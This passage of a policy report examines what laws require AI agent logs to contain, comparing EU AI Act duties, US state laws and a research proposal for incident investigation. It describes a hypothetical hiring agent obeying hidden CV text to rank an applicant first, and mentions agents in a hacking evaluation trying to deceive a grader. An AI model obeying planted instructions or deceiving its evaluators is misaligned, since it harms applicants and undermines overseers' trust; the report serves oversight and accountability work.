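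OpenAI says it has now changed both. Kwon told the hearing that the company monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use, and that it notifies victims even before it fully understands an incident. He said the alarm allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case. Agents that do research on the web will remain difficult to monitor, because the alarm has to distinguish an unusual request to a public website from an attack on it.

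## What the law requires agent logs to contain

Anthropic and OpenAI found their old incidents because they had chosen to keep transcripts. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs of their AI systems, but it requires much less detail than those transcripts contain. The requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and it starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

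### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate risk class for agents. An agent's risk class depends mainly on its intended purpose, and an agent can become high-risk in two ways.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an agent can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product those laws cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second route to high-risk status, so a system that only assists users, automates work or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component.

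An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that books the interviews probably wouldn't be. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. PocketOS's coding agent and the agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation would almost certainly not be high-risk, because Annex III lists neither job.

The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes. The bodies that assess AI systems use these codes to state which technologies they are competent to examine.

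### Recording events and keeping the logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
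- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own staff can be both.

Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

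Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so if a hiring agent calls an outside service to check qualifications, neither article requires the employer to keep records that only the outside service holds.

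Keeping the logs may not be enough in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

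The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. That rule would matter after an incident like Replit's, where rolling back the database could also have removed part of the agent's conversation.

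The 15 days run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the deadline never starts if its logs never reveal one. Article 73 also requires the report to go to an authority, not to the victim, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a delay like the one in telling Services Australia. The European Commission released a reporting template for comment in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

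Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. This duty can apply to an agent's developer even when the agent isn't high-risk. It requires records about an incident, which is narrower than a duty to log every run in case one occurs. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover the Article 55 duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

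### When the duties begin

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Both dates come from the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| Duty | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Event recording (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
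| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the dates in the table. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

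A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully marketed by that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change in design, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether it does. A company relying on the exemption would need good records of every change.

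### What the Act leaves open

Suppose an employer's agent ranks 300 applicants, and one CV contains hidden text telling any AI system to put that applicant first. The agent does so. A log containing only the time, the applicant's number and the rank would show the result, but as with the poisoned proposal, an investigator would need the exact text the model received to find the cause.

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, reasoning text or tool calls, and it sets no log format. It also doesn't require hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering, so an operator could apparently keep its logs in an ordinary editable file.

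A regulator could reasonably conclude that the Act implicitly requires a hiring agent's log to include model inputs. Logs must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and investigators can't identify most prompt injections from a log without those inputs. But the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a provider could argue that the time, the result and the name of the CV file are enough. It will remain uncertain which reading will prevail until regulators or courts decide.

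Technical standards could settle much of this earlier. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was a draft for voting in 2025. European standards bodies were also drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, the European Union still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The ISO standard would remain voluntary after publication. Its main legal value would come if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, because systems that followed it would then be presumed to meet the requirements it covered. Following the IETF draft on agent audit trails creates no such presumption.

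The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring systems after release. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to act on the monitoring guidance. The original Act would have imposed a common monitoring template, but the Omnibus made the template voluntary. This gives providers more flexibility but may make it harder for investigators to compare evidence from different companies.

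Regulators can ask for more once they open an inquiry. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary and to give it access to their systems. It can also fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. The office has five years to act on an infringement, but a retention order can't recover a log that a company lawfully deleted after six months.

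### The position in the United States

The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which develops practical security guidance with companies, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. The paper raises the question of how agents could verifiably log their actions and link them to a person's authorization. It only proposes a project and invites comments, so it doesn't require anyone to keep logs, and the center's finished guides are voluntary.

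California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers only certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify. Its agents tried to deceive a grader, but OpenAI could argue that this didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

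California's law doesn't require agent logs. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. This rule covers policies and assessments but not transcripts.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but doesn't prescribe what agent logs must contain either. Both laws encourage logging indirectly, since a developer needs evidence to write a report. But as with Article 73, a developer that keeps poor records may never discover the incident.

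### What investigators would need

The proposal by Ezell and colleagues goes much further than any of these laws. It separates what should go in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would contain non-sensitive or redacted parts of the log, the exact model version and basic facts about each tool. Developers and deployers would keep the complete inputs and outputs and share them only when an investigator needed them.

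The table compares the proposal with the express minimum in the EU Act.

| Information | Proposal | EU minimum for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| System and user prompts | Keep in full | Not named |
| Web pages, emails and other material the agent read | Keep in full | Not named, except matched input in remote biometric identification |
| Reasoning text | Keep in full | Not named |
| Model outputs and tool calls | Keep in full | Events relevant to Article 12's three purposes |
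| Inputs and outputs of filters and other parts of the harness | Keep in full | Events relevant to the same purposes |
| Times, user and session identifiers | Attach to the logs | Times of use and human verifiers, for remote biometric identification only |
| Model version and run settings | Put in the incident report | Version in the technical documentation; run settings not named |
| Changes to the model and harness | Keep a change log | Relevant changes in the technical documentation, kept for ten years |
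| Tool permissions, state and errors | Keep | Not named |
| Access to the model for reruns | Provide securely if the incident is serious enough | AI Office can order access to systems it supervises |
| Retention | A default period, longer for risky uses or after an incident | At least six months |

In the hiring case, only the first three rows could reveal why the agent chose the applicant, and the Act does not mention any of them. The retention periods are also odd, because a provider must wait ten years before deleting documents that describe how the system should work, but only six months before deleting the record of what it did.

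The proposal also has gaps. It doesn't include tamper evidence, so an investigator could receive a complete transcript with no way to check whether someone had edited it. Companies also can't keep reasoning text they never receive in readable form, such as the encrypted blocks in Codex. Ezell and colleagues recognise that the reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that without regulation their scheme depends on companies volunteering. They also doubt that regulators have enough technical staff to analyse the material.

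### Personal data and the duty to delete

An archive of full transcripts would help investigators, but it would also be valuable to a thief. A full transcript of the hiring agent's work would contain 300 people's job histories and contact details, and transcripts of coding agents often contain passwords and API keys.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances. An exception applies where another law requires the organisation to keep the data, and this exception should cover the logs required by Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act.

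The exception is much less useful for material the AI Act doesn't clearly require. If an applicant asks the employer to erase the copy of their CV in the model's input, the employer can't rely on Article 12 alone. It would need another ground, such as defending a legal claim or a legitimate interest in security. Because the Act is vague about model inputs, the most useful evidence is harder to justify keeping. A standard that expressly required certain agents' inputs to be logged would help.

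The argument for longer retention is that people discover incidents slowly. Keeping transcripts for six months would have covered the delays at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, while 30 days would have covered only the delay at AISI. These cases probably understate the need, because people are unlikely to discover an incident if its records are gone before anyone looks.

People named in the logs may want them kept too. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards. An applicant who challenges a rejection eight months later will have a weaker case if the employer has deleted the log.

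However, keeping logs longer increases storage costs and the amount a thief could steal. A company that produces 10,000 transcripts a day holds 300,000 under a 30-day policy and about 1.8 million under a six-month one. Ezell and colleagues also note that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all.

In 2025, by their account, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They similarly recommend a default period for everything, extended if an investigation begins. They would also allow longer retention from the start for agents that make purchases, give financial advice or handle weapons-related content. This is a better compromise than one period for every agent, because it keeps the most personal data only where the evidence is most likely to matter. It still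 depends on someone noticing a problem, or correctly judging the risk, before the default period ends.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they don't store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. These customers can still log everything their own harness sends and receives. If a customer doesn't, there may be no copy of the model's input anywhere. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for these agreements, which could reduce misuse. A model company could also require customers to keep their own logs as a condition of the agreement.

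Redacting sensitive text before it is written to the log can reduce the harm from a leak, but it might also remove the hidden instruction that caused the incident. Redacting only the copy given to investigators preserves the evidence, but the operator then has to protect the original. Passwords and keys are still worth redacting before logging, because investigators rarely need their actual values. The harness can replace each one with a label that stays the same throughout the log, such as "key 7", so that investigators can follow its use without being able to log in with it.

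Operators can also limit who sees the unredacted version and record each time someone opens it. Outsiders then have to trust the few people with access. Ezell and colleagues propose releasing part of the incident data publicly, or reporting trends regularly to an oversight body. Partial release still gives a lot of discretion to whoever chooses what to release. OpenAI, for example, decided which passages of its agents' reasoning the public could read.
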